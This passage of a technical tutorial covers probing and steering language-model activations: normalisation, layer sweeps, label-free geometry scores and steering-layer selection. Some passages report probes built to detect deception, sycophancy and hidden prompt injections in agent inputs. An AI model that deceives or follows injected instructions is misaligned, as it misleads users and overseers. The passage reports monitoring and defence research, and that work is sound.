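
Normalising banana prompts and shed prompts with separate means removes both Δ₁ and Δ₂. The accuracy of CCS rose from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of a related method, which uses the top principal component of the difference vectors, rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The researchers applied the ordinary normalisation to the test data, so the probes could not rely on cluster information.

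The method can also remove the property itself. If a cluster contains only favourable reviews, "positive" is the true answer for every prompt in it, and subtracting the cluster's mean removes the truth signal. The gain in accuracy suggests that this wasn't a large problem when the distraction was random words, but clusters in other data might follow the label more closely. Checking the balance of labels in each cluster requires at least a few labelled examples. Laurito and colleagues also note that normalisation cannot separate a model's knowledge from what it is simulating, such as a character's opinion.

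In later work on label-free methods, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) dropped the probe and fine-tuned models on labels they had generated themselves, chosen to be consistent with each other. This worked well on tasks such as checking maths answers, but the method still cannot find a concept that is not already salient to the model.

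## Choosing a layer to probe

The labels used to train a probe can also be used to choose its layer, with a layer sweep that fits a probe at each layer and compares their scores on held-out examples. Other methods rank layers by the geometry of their activations and need no labels. These methods have to improve on a labelled sweep, which takes only seconds or minutes because probes are quick to fit.

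### The labelled sweep

The mass-mean sweep that Bajwa and Poesio ran over 32 layers for each of their three behaviours is a good model. In practice, it takes five steps:

1. Set the test data aside before looking at any layer.
2. Divide the training pairs into five folds, with both members of a pair always in the same fold.
3. At each layer, compute the difference in means on four folds, score the inputs in the fifth, and calculate the AUROC. Repeat until every fold has been the fifth.
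4. Average the five AUROCs at each layer and choose the earliest layer with the highest average.
5. Refit the probe at that layer on all the training data and score it once on the test data.

The sweep needs only 160 fits. Averaging the five AUROCs is better than pooling the scores from all folds, because each fold's direction has its own length, so its scores are on their own scale.

Splitting pairs between the training and test folds makes the probe look worse than it is. Suppose a positive input is in the test fold, its negative partner is among n negative training inputs, and T is the squared length of the component their activations share, which reflects things like topic and wording. The partner contributes −1/n of its activation to the probe direction, which lowers the positive input's score by about T/n. In the same way, a negative test input's score rises by about T/n if its partner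 is in training. If the class means are 2 apart, the average scores of the two classes should differ by 4. With T = 99 and n = 100, splitting every pair cuts this difference to about 2. T varies between layers, so splitting pairs can also change which layer scores best.

The table shows the chosen layers and the AUROC of the probe used to choose them, a mass-mean probe that averages over tokens. The familiar test data come from the same source as the training data.

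| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validation | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.654 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.737 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.802 |

Cross-validation predicted results on familiar data to within about 0.013, but not on unfamiliar data. For deception, the two unfamiliar sets gave very different results. In the easier set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers and differ only in their instructions. In the harder set, a character in a role-play either lies or tells the truth, so the answers differ. The best of five probes reached only 0.706 on the role-plays.

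AUROC can also stay fairly high while a probe misses most positives at a low false alarm rate. On familiar data, a logistic regression probe with learned weights for each token caught 94% of high-stakes conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On unfamiliar data, it caught only 7%, although its AUROC was still 0.755. A researcher who needs few false alarms should compare layers by the catch rate at a low false alarm rate, which takes at least a few hundred negative examples to measure.

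Bajwa and Poesio also show why it is risky to copy a layer from another study. To probe for high stakes, McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in a larger model, about 39% of the way up. Bajwa and Poesio used the same training data and chose layer 20 of 32, or 62.5%. They suggest that the larger model understands the stakes earlier. But the two studies also used different probes and selection scores, so model size may not fully explain the difference.

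### Taking the best of many layers

The highest AUROC in a sweep is likely to be an overestimate, because choosing the maximum favours layers whose estimates are high by chance. With 100 examples per class, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent, normally distributed errors, the best one would score about 0.86 on average, because the largest of 32 such errors averages about two standard errors. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real bias is smaller. If the 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the best would average about 0.84.

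If all the layers are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score does no harm, but the reported score is too high. If they differ, chance can also lead to choosing a worse layer. Reporting a result from data that were not used to choose the layer avoids the inflated score. When a data set is too small to spare those examples, nested cross-validation helps. It holds out each fold in turn, runs the entire sweep on the others, and tests the winning layer on the held-out fold. The average score measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. If the winning layer varies widely between folds, the data give little evidence about which layer is best.

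Researchers sometimes choose the layer that scores best on the test set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. It reports the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out attacks and calls this a "descriptive maximum". This result shows how strong the signal is but does not test a method of choosing layers. For practical use, the paper recommends choosing the layer on a small, separate set of labelled examples and then keeping it fixed.

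The way a layer is chosen can change a study's conclusions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones in textbook-style text. They then tested the probes on new facts written in that style and in three others: a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and slang. A new style lowered the AUROC by 0.095 on average when they picked the best layer for each model and style on the test data, and by about 0.160 when they chose the layer without seeing the new styles.

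They also tested the probes on two other collections of exam questions, with the layer fixed in advance, and found drops of 0.12 and 0.21. They describe these collections as a greater challenge than a change of style, but they chose the layer differently when they tested a change of style. With the layer fixed in advance there too, the drop for a new style is between 0.12 and 0.21.

### Plateaus

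Many layers often do about equally well. In Bajwa and Poesio's sweep for deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000. Mishra and colleagues tested every second layer, and a median of eight layers, roughly half of those tested, had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's.

Two layers can differ in AUROC even if their confidence intervals overlap, so treating overlap as a tie can count too many layers as equivalent. Because the probes classify the same examples and make many of the same mistakes, the difference between two AUROCs is usually much less uncertain than either AUROC alone. It is better to resample the examples, keeping pairs together, and calculate the difference in AUROC for each resample.

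A simple rule is to treat all layers within one standard error of the best as tied. Choosing the earliest of these saves computation if the network runs only to supply activations to the probe, because the later layers can be skipped. If new data may differ from the training data, a layer in the middle of a plateau of tied layers is probably safer, because a small change in where the signal is strongest could push a layer at the edge off the plateau. A peak only one layer wide is suspect, because activations in neighbouring layers are so similar that a real signal should rarely vanish at the next layer.

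A plateau at the top of the scale may also mean that the test is too easy. The poor result on the role-plays suggests this was the case for deception. Bajwa and Poesio tested detection only at the chosen layer, so another layer on the plateau might have done better. When the training set is this easy, the only way to find out is to use a harder validation set.

### When the best layer changes on new data

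Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable. Most layers performed similarly on data like the training data, but early and final layers lost more accuracy than middle ones on different data. The table shows results for one kind of probe, a small neural network, on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

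| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other data sets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

On Gemma-2-9B, the two layers were almost tied on familiar data, at 0.58 and 0.56. When the probes were trained on several data sets for a different task, the layers scored 0.30 and 0.06. A layer sweep on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this difference. But choosing a better layer did not make the probes reliable. The probability Llama assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe training, scored 0.57, better than the middle-layer probe in every row except the first.

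Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in vision transformers. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, they report that deeper layers gave worse probes mainly when the probe's images differed from those the network was trained on. This is a different kind of shift, between the network's training data and the probe's, but the result is also a reason not to use the last layer by default.

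The sweep should include the kind of change in data that the probe will face in use. If the training data come from several sources, a researcher can hold out whole sources, as they would whole topics, and choose the layer with the best average or worst-case performance on them. If a few labelled examples from the new setting are available, the researcher can use them to choose among the layers on the plateau, then exclude them from the final test.

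Changing layers will not always help. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on the same new data. The activations still contained the information, but its relationship to correctness had changed. Refitting the probe on a few new examples may help more than moving it to another layer.

### Scores that need no labels

Label-free scores measure how activations spread out at each layer. Most start from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a matrix with one activation per row. If the activations are centred, the squared singular values are proportional to the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components.

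| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Effective rank, or RankMe | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the σ |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, using shares of the singular values or of the variances |
| Participation ratio | (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) |
| IsoScore | How evenly variance is spread over all dimensions, from 0 (one direction) to 1 (all directions equally) |
| Intrinsic dimension | N / Σ log(r₂/r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are each input's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and N is the number of inputs |

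The first four scores measure how many directions the activations use. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 100. They differ when one direction dominates. With singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 3.5 and the participation ratio is 1.7, because squaring gives the largest value more weight. The participation ratio is also one divided by the variance of the cosine between unrelated centred inputs, so a layer where these cosines vary widely has a low participation ratio.

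These scores might track probe accuracy because points that spread over more directions are easier to separate with a linear boundary. A probe is also easier to fit when no direction it needs has tiny variance. But the scores don't distinguish directions that carry the property from directions that carry noise, so adding noise in 100 new directions raises the effective rank even though it makes the property harder to read.

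Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it extends in three directions. We can estimate the intrinsic dimension from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours, because in high dimensions the second-nearest is hardly further away than the nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is d, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in 2 dimensions and 1.04 in 20.

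There are plausible reasons to probe layers with either high or low intrinsic dimension. A high value could mean that a layer represents many independent features of the input, while a low value could mean that it has reduced the inputs to a few useful categories. Researchers have found evidence for both.

### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, combined several of these measures into one score, the Stable Geometry Index (SGI):

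G = R + C + S + P

To calculate the combined score, they rescale each measure across the layers of one model and add the results. They choose the layer with the highest score, or the latest of the tied layers if there is a tie.

| Term | Formula | Highest possible value | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (1 − x)² | 1 | A power law fits the singular values badly |
| C | Z(1 + Z) | 2 | A high effective rank |
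| S | (1 − κ) + (1 − rank of κ) + δ | 3 | A small ratio of largest to smallest singular value, and a high intrinsic dimension |
| P | d⁴(1 − d), rescaled | 1 | A layer about 80% of the way up |

Here x is how well a straight line fits a log-log plot of the singular values against their positions in the ranking. Z is the logarithm of the effective rank, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, δ is the logarithm of the intrinsic dimension, and d is the layer's relative depth. All but d are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

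The study covers 25 models and 13 data sets, but the main test of SGI uses 12 encoders, which are models such as BERT that read a whole text at once and do not generate text. This test covers 383 combinations of model, data set, token-pooling method, and probe type. Gains are measured in percentage points relative to a probe on the final layer.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Average gain | Chose one of the three best layers |
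|---|---|---|
| Best layer in hindsight | 3.00 | 100% |
| SGI | 1.20 | 52% |
| Effective rank or RankMe | 0.45 | 43% |
| Final layer | 0 | 39% |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 40% |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 | 41% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 35% |
| IsoScore | −2.07 | 35% |

SGI recovered 40% of the possible gain, and most of the older scores did worse than always using the last layer. The 95% confidence interval for SGI's gain runs from 0.85 to 1.54 points. Picking the best layer in hindsight favors layers that scored well by chance, so the true possible gain is probably below 3.00 points.

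Much of SGI's gain comes from the depth term P, which does not depend on the activations. Without it, the gain falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points. The researchers set P to peak at 80% of the network's depth because earlier probing studies had found the best layers there. The table has no baseline that always picks the layer at 80% depth, so we can't tell how much the geometry adds to that rule. Effective rank does matter, though, since removing C brings the gain to zero.

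Batra and colleagues also compared SGI with a probe that learns from labels how to mix all the layers. SGI scored 0.697 and the probe scored 0.683. However, the final layer alone scored 0.692, so the probe was a weak baseline. Comparing SGI with a labelled sweep would have been more informative.

Evidence is much weaker for the models that most people now probe. Text-generating models without an encoder gained an average of 0.11 points, measured only on multiple-choice questions. An extra test on Qwen3.5-4B showed a gain of 0.89 points, but from just six results. Gains were larger for models that combine an encoder with a text generator (6.51 points) and for models trained to produce sentence embeddings (2.33 points).

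### Layer selection for detecting hallucinations

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested label-free scores on chat models. Their probes were small neural networks that used the activation at an answer's last token to predict whether the answer was wrong. Most tasks had 9,000 labelled training examples and 1,000 validation examples.

In many models, intrinsic dimension rises to one peak in the middle layers and another, often higher, near the end. The middle peak may reflect the meaning of the text, and the late one the details of wording that the model needs to predict the next token. In the experiments behind the FEPoID rule, choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension often led to the end of the network, where probes performed poorly. FEPoID instead takes the first peak, unless intrinsic dimension dips and then climbs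 steadily to a higher value within a set number of layers, which is seven for most models.

The table compares the average AUROC for different selection rules on five question-answering data sets. The validation loss rule uses labels and selects the layer whose probe has the lowest error on the validation examples.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 |
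| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |

Curvature is the average angle by which the activations turn from one token to the next, and the curvature rule picks the layer where it is smallest. FEPoID matched the labelled method on Llama and slightly beat it on Mistral. On summaries it did better, averaging 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing by validation loss did slightly better, at 0.711 against 0.706. The researchers did not test choosing by validation AUROC, although AUROC is the measure they report. Loss also depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, so the layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUROC.

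The label-free rule saves only time here, because the probe needs labelled examples anyway. Calculating intrinsic dimension at all 32 layers took about 10 seconds, while training and validating all the probes took about 30 seconds. The choice of token mattered far more. Llama's average rose from 0.725 to 0.875 when the researchers took the activation at the end of the answer's first sentence, because its answers often rambled or contradicted themselves later on.

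They also fitted linear probes at the three layers on each side of the chosen one in Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of news topics, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984, so the choice hardly mattered there. On one hallucination data set, three successive layers scored 0.885, 0.792 and 0.856. Because neighbouring layers have such similar activations, this drop and recovery probably reflects an unstable fit, and a single sweep may rank those layers incorrectly.

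### Combining labels and geometry

LOES, short for Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection, uses both labels and geometry. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, designed it to choose three or four layers whose activations a probe then reads together. It adds one layer at a time, picking the one with the lowest score:

score = error + α(1 − evenness) + γ × overlap − η × spread

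The error comes from a ridge probe, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, which has an exact solution. The probe uses only the part of a layer's activations that the already chosen layers cannot predict, and is fit to what those layers leave unexplained. Evenness is the mean of the variances along the principal components divided by their standard deviation. Overlap is the layer's similarity to the most similar layer already chosen. Spread is the average area of the triangles between random sets of three class means. The score's weights are α = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1. The score for choosing the first layer uses only error and evenness.

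The researchers used 20% of the training data to choose layers. The table shows accuracy with ModernBERT, a 22-layer encoder, on two tasks that involve sorting requests to a digital assistant by subject.

| Layers | Task 1 | Task 2 | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 62.8% | 78.1% | – |
| Last four layers | 63.4% | 79.2% | – |
| Four random layers | 77.5% | 93.9% | – |
| Four best layers by individual probes | 78.8% | 94.6% | 840 seconds |
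| LOES, four layers | 78.5% | 94.5% | 5 seconds |

Four randomly chosen layers achieved more than 90% of LOES's gain over the last layer. Most of the benefit in these tasks came from using layers at different depths, and choosing them carefully added about a percentage point. The comparison doesn't include the best single layer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from combining layers and how much from using earlier ones.

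LOES did better against other selection scores. On seven text-classification tasks, it averaged 64.9% on ModernBERT, compared with 61.2% for four layers chosen by intrinsic dimension, 61.1% by entropy and 55.7% by curvature. The gaps were smaller on BERT-large, where LOES averaged 73.3% and curvature, the best of the other three scores, averaged 72.1%. A search on BERT-base tried all 220 sets of three layers, and LOES came within 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points of the best set on two tasks.

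LOES fits a labelled probe at every layer it considers, so its five-second runtime comes mainly from using an exact formula. The slow alternative trained each probe for five passes through the data. A plain labelled sweep with mass-mean or ridge probes would be about as fast as LOES and would need no geometry.

### How far label-free scores can be trusted

A label-free score that works for one kind of model may fail for another. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) calculated such scores for 260 vision models and correlated them with linear-probe accuracy on six image data sets. They compared the final layers of different models, so their results are only indirect evidence about comparing layers within one model.

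Low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent sign of an accurate model. The rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy was about −0.6 on two sets of everyday objects and −0.76 on flowers, but only −0.18 on scenes and −0.21 on satellite images. For ResNets, the correlation was not significant on four of the six data sets.

Pooling models with different architectures can hide how well a score predicts accuracy. RankMe's correlations with accuracy were weak to moderate across all models, between 0.09 and 0.46, but within each of four types of architecture, the correlation was significant in 23 of 24 cases and often above 0.7. Another score, which measures how tightly activations cluster, strongly predicted accuracy on five of the data sets for models trained without labels, but not for models trained with labels.

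Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these scores to rank different architectures together. Layers of one network share an architecture and a training objective, which removes two of the causes of unreliability. But a rule for choosing layers still has to work on models its designers did not test, and SGI's gain nearly vanished on text generators.

It is also unsettled whether high or low intrinsic dimension is better. Low intrinsic dimension went with better accuracy across vision models, yet SGI gives higher scores to high intrinsic dimension, and FEPoID uses an early peak in it. These findings can all be true, because comparing layers within a model is different from comparing whole models. But neither a high nor a low value is a reliably good sign without testing on the kind of model being probed.

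### Choosing with few labels

The number of labels limits how finely a sweep can rank layers. At an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.07 with 20 examples per class, 0.03 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. Twenty per class are enough to rule out layers where a probe is close to guessing, but not to choose between layers with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. Label-free scores don't solve this, since their average gains are only about a point and depend on the type of model.

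If labels are available, it is therefore best to run the sweep first and drop the layers that are clearly worse, even if one of them has the best label-free score. That score can then break ties among the remaining layers, though a layer in the middle of the plateau is as reasonable a choice.

Label-free scores are most useful before any labels exist. Saving the activations of a million tokens at all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 520 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Saving only eight layers cuts this to about 130 gigabytes. Those eight can include layers chosen with SGI or FEPoID and a few evenly spaced ones in case the score is wrong. The scores can also save time if each probe is slow to train, such as a neural network that reads whole conversations.

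## Choosing a layer to steer from contrast pairs, before any steering

A layer sweep takes far more compute for steering than for probing, so a score that finds good layers in advance is more useful for steering. Several research groups have proposed scores that need only the activations of the contrast pairs. Most of these scores are high where the two classes are far apart or where the difference vectors point the same way. The newest one is high where the difference vectors vary a lot, so using different scores can lead to very different layer choices for the same behaviour.

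### Class separation and directional agreement

The discriminability index, d′, measures how well the classes separate along the steering direction. If z is the score that a mass-mean probe gives an activation, then

d′ = |mean of z⁺ − mean of z⁻| / √(½ × (variance of z⁺ + variance of z⁻))

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the values for activations with and without the property. In the toy case from the first section, these scores were 15, 9 and 3 with the property and 6, 0 and −6 without it. The means are 9 apart and the variance in each class is 24, so d′ is 1.84.

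If z is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below x. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. For the toy case the formula gives 0.90, close to the 0.89 we counted directly. So d′ carries much the same information as the AUROC of a mass-mean probe, but it has no ceiling. Values of 4 and 6 both correspond to an AUROC above 0.997, so d′ can still rank layers that all look perfect by AUROC.

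Steering moves every activation along this line by the same amount. If the classes barely overlap, an activation's position on the line mostly reflects the behaviour, and steering moves a typical negative activation into the positive range. If they overlap heavily, most of the variation along the line comes from something other than the behaviour.

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference vector δᵢ and the steering vector s, which is their mean:

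agreement = (1/N) × Σᵢ cos(δᵢ, s)

Whatever the two members of a pair share, such as topic and wording, adds to the variance within each class and lowers d′, but it cancels in the difference vector. In the toy case, the second coordinate ranges from 1 to 5 among activations with the property, but it is exactly 3 in every difference vector. The agreement is 0.97, although d′ is only moderate.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested both measures on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about how an AI assistant behaves. In one set, the target behaviour is taking 10 dollars now instead of 100 dollars in a week. Braun computed each steering vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, then steered the model on 500 other questions and measured the change in the gap between its raw scores for the two possible answers.

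Steering shifted about a third of all test questions in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Datasets with higher d′ or higher directional agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. All of these rank correlations were statistically significant, and the two measures also correlated with each other.

Braun always steered at layer 13, so the result shows which behaviours can be steered reliably, but not that either measure can pick the best layer for a given behaviour. Behaviours differ in how coherent their questions are, whereas all the layers in a sweep process the same questions.

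The separation figures are also too high because they come from the same activations that produced the directions. Braun found that directions from logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis cleanly separated even behaviours that steer badly. This would happen for almost any behaviour, because a flat boundary can nearly always split 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even with random labels.

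The difference in means has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the labels are random, each class has n examples, and the activations vary equally in r directions. The two class means then differ by chance, and along the line between them

d′ ≈ √(2r/n)

With 100 directions, this gives 0.9 for 250 examples per class and 3.2 for 20. The bias is larger at layers where the variance is spread over more directions, so it can change the ranking. Computing the direction from some of the pairs and d′ from the others removes the bias.

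### High agreement can come from the prompts

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the contrast pairs. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the final answer. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven formats steered about equally well on average. Behaviours that steered well with one format also tended to steer well with the others. A low cosine between two candidate vectors is therefore not a reason to discard either.

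Pairs whose prompts included an instruction or examples had much higher directional agreement. When those prompts left out the answer, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets. But these vectors steered no better than the others. A likely reason is that the added text is the same in every pair, so it affects every difference vector in nearly the same way.

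Agreement can therefore only be meaningfully compared between two layers on the same prompts. Even then, the lowest layers can look better than they are. If every positive example ends in "A" and every negative one in "B", the difference vectors at the last token of layer 0 are all identical and the agreement is exactly 1, even though the model has not yet computed anything about the behaviour. Making "B" the positive answer in half the pairs fixes this, because half the vectors then point the other way.

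### The opposite-sign rule

*Selective Steering* picks one direction d for the whole network and steers only at layers where the class means lie on opposite sides of zero along it:

(μ⁺ · d) × (μ⁻ · d) < 0

The rationale is that the property is clearly represented at a layer if one class scores positive and the other negative. But this depends on where zero is. Let a be the dot product of d with the midpoint of the two class means, and let g be half the gap between the class means along d. The two factors are then a + g and a − g, and their product is

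a² − g²

The rule therefore holds when the midpoint's distance from zero is less than half the gap between the class means. For example, two layers could both have class means 2 apart and a spread of 1 within each class, so d′ is 2 at both. The layer with its midpoint at 0.5 has class means of 1.5 and −0.5 and passes, while the one with its midpoint at 1.5 has class means of 2.5 and 0.5 and fails.

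Centring on the pooled mean removes the distinction, because centred class means always point in opposite directions. For classes of equal size, a becomes 0 and the product is −g², which is negative at every layer where the class means differ along d. Subtracting some other mean, such as that of general web text, can make the product positive or negative.

In the toy case, with d along the second axis, the class means are at 3 and 0, so their product is 0 and the layer fails. Subtracting 1 from the second coordinate of every activation moves the means to 2 and −1, and the layer passes. The shift leaves every difference vector and d′ unchanged.

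*Selective Steering* rotates activations about zero instead of adding a vector, so the position of zero matters for its method. For additive steering, d′ is a better measure of class separation because it doesn't depend on the reference point. The rule that picks the layers where opposite classes have the lowest raw cosine similarly depends on the shared mean.

### Searching only where the pairs agree

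*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* tests directional agreement as a way to choose layers for one behaviour at a time. Its 20 concepts range from sycophancy to bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors at every layer. The score is their average pairwise cosine:

A = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

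If there are many difference vectors and they have similar lengths, A is about the square of the agreement measure above, so the two rank layers in nearly the same order. With few pairs, A is safer because the measure above compares each vector with a mean that includes it. On that measure, N unrelated vectors would score about 1/√N, which is 0.22 for 20 pairs, while their average pairwise cosine would be about 0.

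A also determines how many pairs a steering vector needs. For difference vectors of equal length, the cosine between the average of n of them and the true mean direction is about

1 / √(1 + (1 − A)/(nA))

With A = 0.1, ten pairs give a cosine of 0.73 and 100 pairs give 0.96. This fits Braun's finding that vectors for the more steerable behaviours converged with fewer pairs. It also means that fast convergence and high agreement are not separate pieces of evidence.

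The researchers computed A from activations at the last token of the prompt. They built the steering vectors from activations averaged over the answer, which steered better. When they tested every fifth layer at three strengths, layers with a high A were much more likely to steer well at one or more of them.

They then searched over layers and nine strengths in 50 trials per search, using an algorithm that decides what to try next from the results so far. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the average of the two grades was the utility. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest A cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction of 39.8%, averaged over three models. The reduction in trials was largest on Llama 3.3 70B, at 42.7%. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points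 on average.

Each search is measured against its own best result, so a limited search that misses the best layer can still reach 95% of that result quickly. Limiting the layers noticeably lowered final utility for 8 of the 60 model and concept combinations, by more than ten points in the worst case. For the Golden Gate concept on Gemma 2 2B, A peaked in the early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, which weren't among the top 15.

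To predict these failures, the researchers calculated A a second time from the answer activations and correlated the two versions across layers. If the correlation was below 0.2, they searched the top 15 layers from each version. This cut the failures from eight to four, and the search included the best layer in 83% of cases, up from 75%. But the combined list usually has 20 to 25 layers, which is close to a full search on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They also developed the threshold on the same 60 cases they used to report these results.

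Top-15 lists that included the best layer 75% of the time did much better than random lists, which would manage about a third. A tougher comparison is a fixed block of neighbouring layers. The paper lists the layer of the best intervention found for every concept, so we can count how many fall in the best such block of 15:

| Model | Layers in model | Block of 15 layers | Concepts with their best layer in the block |
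|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 11–25 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 28–42 | 19 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 24–38 | 15 of 20 |

That is 53 of 60, or 88%. The blocks were chosen in hindsight, which favours them, but the comparison still suggests that the best layer varies less between concepts than the researchers imply. Some of the exceptions may not matter much. On two of the models, the best layer for a professional tone was layer 2 or layer 5, perhaps because the models already write that way and light steering at an early layer leaves their output unchanged. Someone who has already steered a few behaviours on a model could use the range of layers that worked as a baseline, and use A only if it does better.

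### Why some concepts take longer to search

Two concepts can have the same A for different reasons. In one, the five prompt pairs disagree about the direction even on the same question. In the other, they agree on each question, but the direction changes from question to question. The researchers separate these cases with a ratio they call granularity:

granularity = γ / A

where γ is the average cosine between difference vectors that share a question. If the direction is the same for every question, γ and A are similar and granularity is near 1. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.4, granularity is 1.5, and a single steering vector has to compromise between questions. Granularity can also fall below 1 when the choice of prompt pair affects the direction more than the question does. On Gemma 3 27B it ran from 0.73 for making up facts to 1.18 for constantly citing books and news outlets.

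Across the 60 combinations, granularity had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the best utility found and 0.37 with the number of trials needed to get near it. The reported ordinary correlation with the number of trials is 0.44. These relationships are moderate, and differences between models may explain part of the first. Gemma 3 27B averaged a granularity of 0.96 and a utility of 87, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.09 and 78. However, the researchers report that most of the correlations within single models were also significant.

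Granularity is averaged over all layers, so it doesn't help to choose one. It helps decide how many trials and steering vectors to use, since a concept with high granularity may warrant more of either. Attempts to build a better single vector for such concepts mostly failed. Reweighting the prompts changed utility by 0.1 points on average, and dropping the most inconsistent prompt lowered it by 0.7 points.

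Cosine similarity also doesn't measure differences in length. The steering vector is a plain average of the difference vectors, so a few very long ones can dominate it, even at a layer where most of them point in similar directions. On Gemma 3 27B, scaling every difference vector to length 1 before averaging improved results for 12 of the 20 concepts. The Golden Gate concept improved most, by 6.5 points, because a few of its difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest.

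### LayerNavigator

LayerNavigator, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a separation score to a consistency score. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the score for a layer is

S = D + C

where C is the average cosine between each difference vector and the steering vector, and D is the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the gap between the classes. Both use standardised activations. A researcher steers at the layers with the highest S.

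D is d′ on a different scale. For classes of equal size,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so a d′ of 2 gives 0.5, a d′ of 4 gives 0.8 and a d′ of 6 gives 0.9. Ranking layers by D alone is the same as ranking them by d′ on standardised activations. In the sum, however, D flattens out as separation improves. Going from a d′ of 6 to a d′ of 8 raises S by only 0.04, which a small change in C can cancel. At layers with well-separated classes, LayerNavigator is therefore mostly a ranking by directional agreement.

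On Qwen2.5-32B, Nguyen and colleagues tested consistency and separation (D) separately. They used the same yes-or-no set-up as in their conscientiousness test and averaged the probability of the matching answer over six traits. Choosing layers by consistency alone gave a higher average than choosing by separation alone, whether they steered one layer (83.0% against 82.8%), two (83.4% against 82.5%) or three (83.2% against 81.9%). It also gave a higher average than the sum of the two when they steered two or three layers. These gaps are small, and the unsteered model already averaged 82.7%, so the result is weak evidence for dropping D. For a trait about religion, steering the single layer with the highest consistency did not change the probability.

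### TopoSteer and the length of a spanning tree

Nguyen and colleagues argue that both parts of LayerNavigator miss something. D describes the two classes and ignores how individual pairs move, while C depends only on the directions of the difference vectors and ignores their lengths. The TopoSteer score measures how widely the difference vectors are spread. It treats each of them as a point and joins all the points with straight lines, using the shortest total length that connects everything. This network is the minimum spanning tree, and its length is the score:

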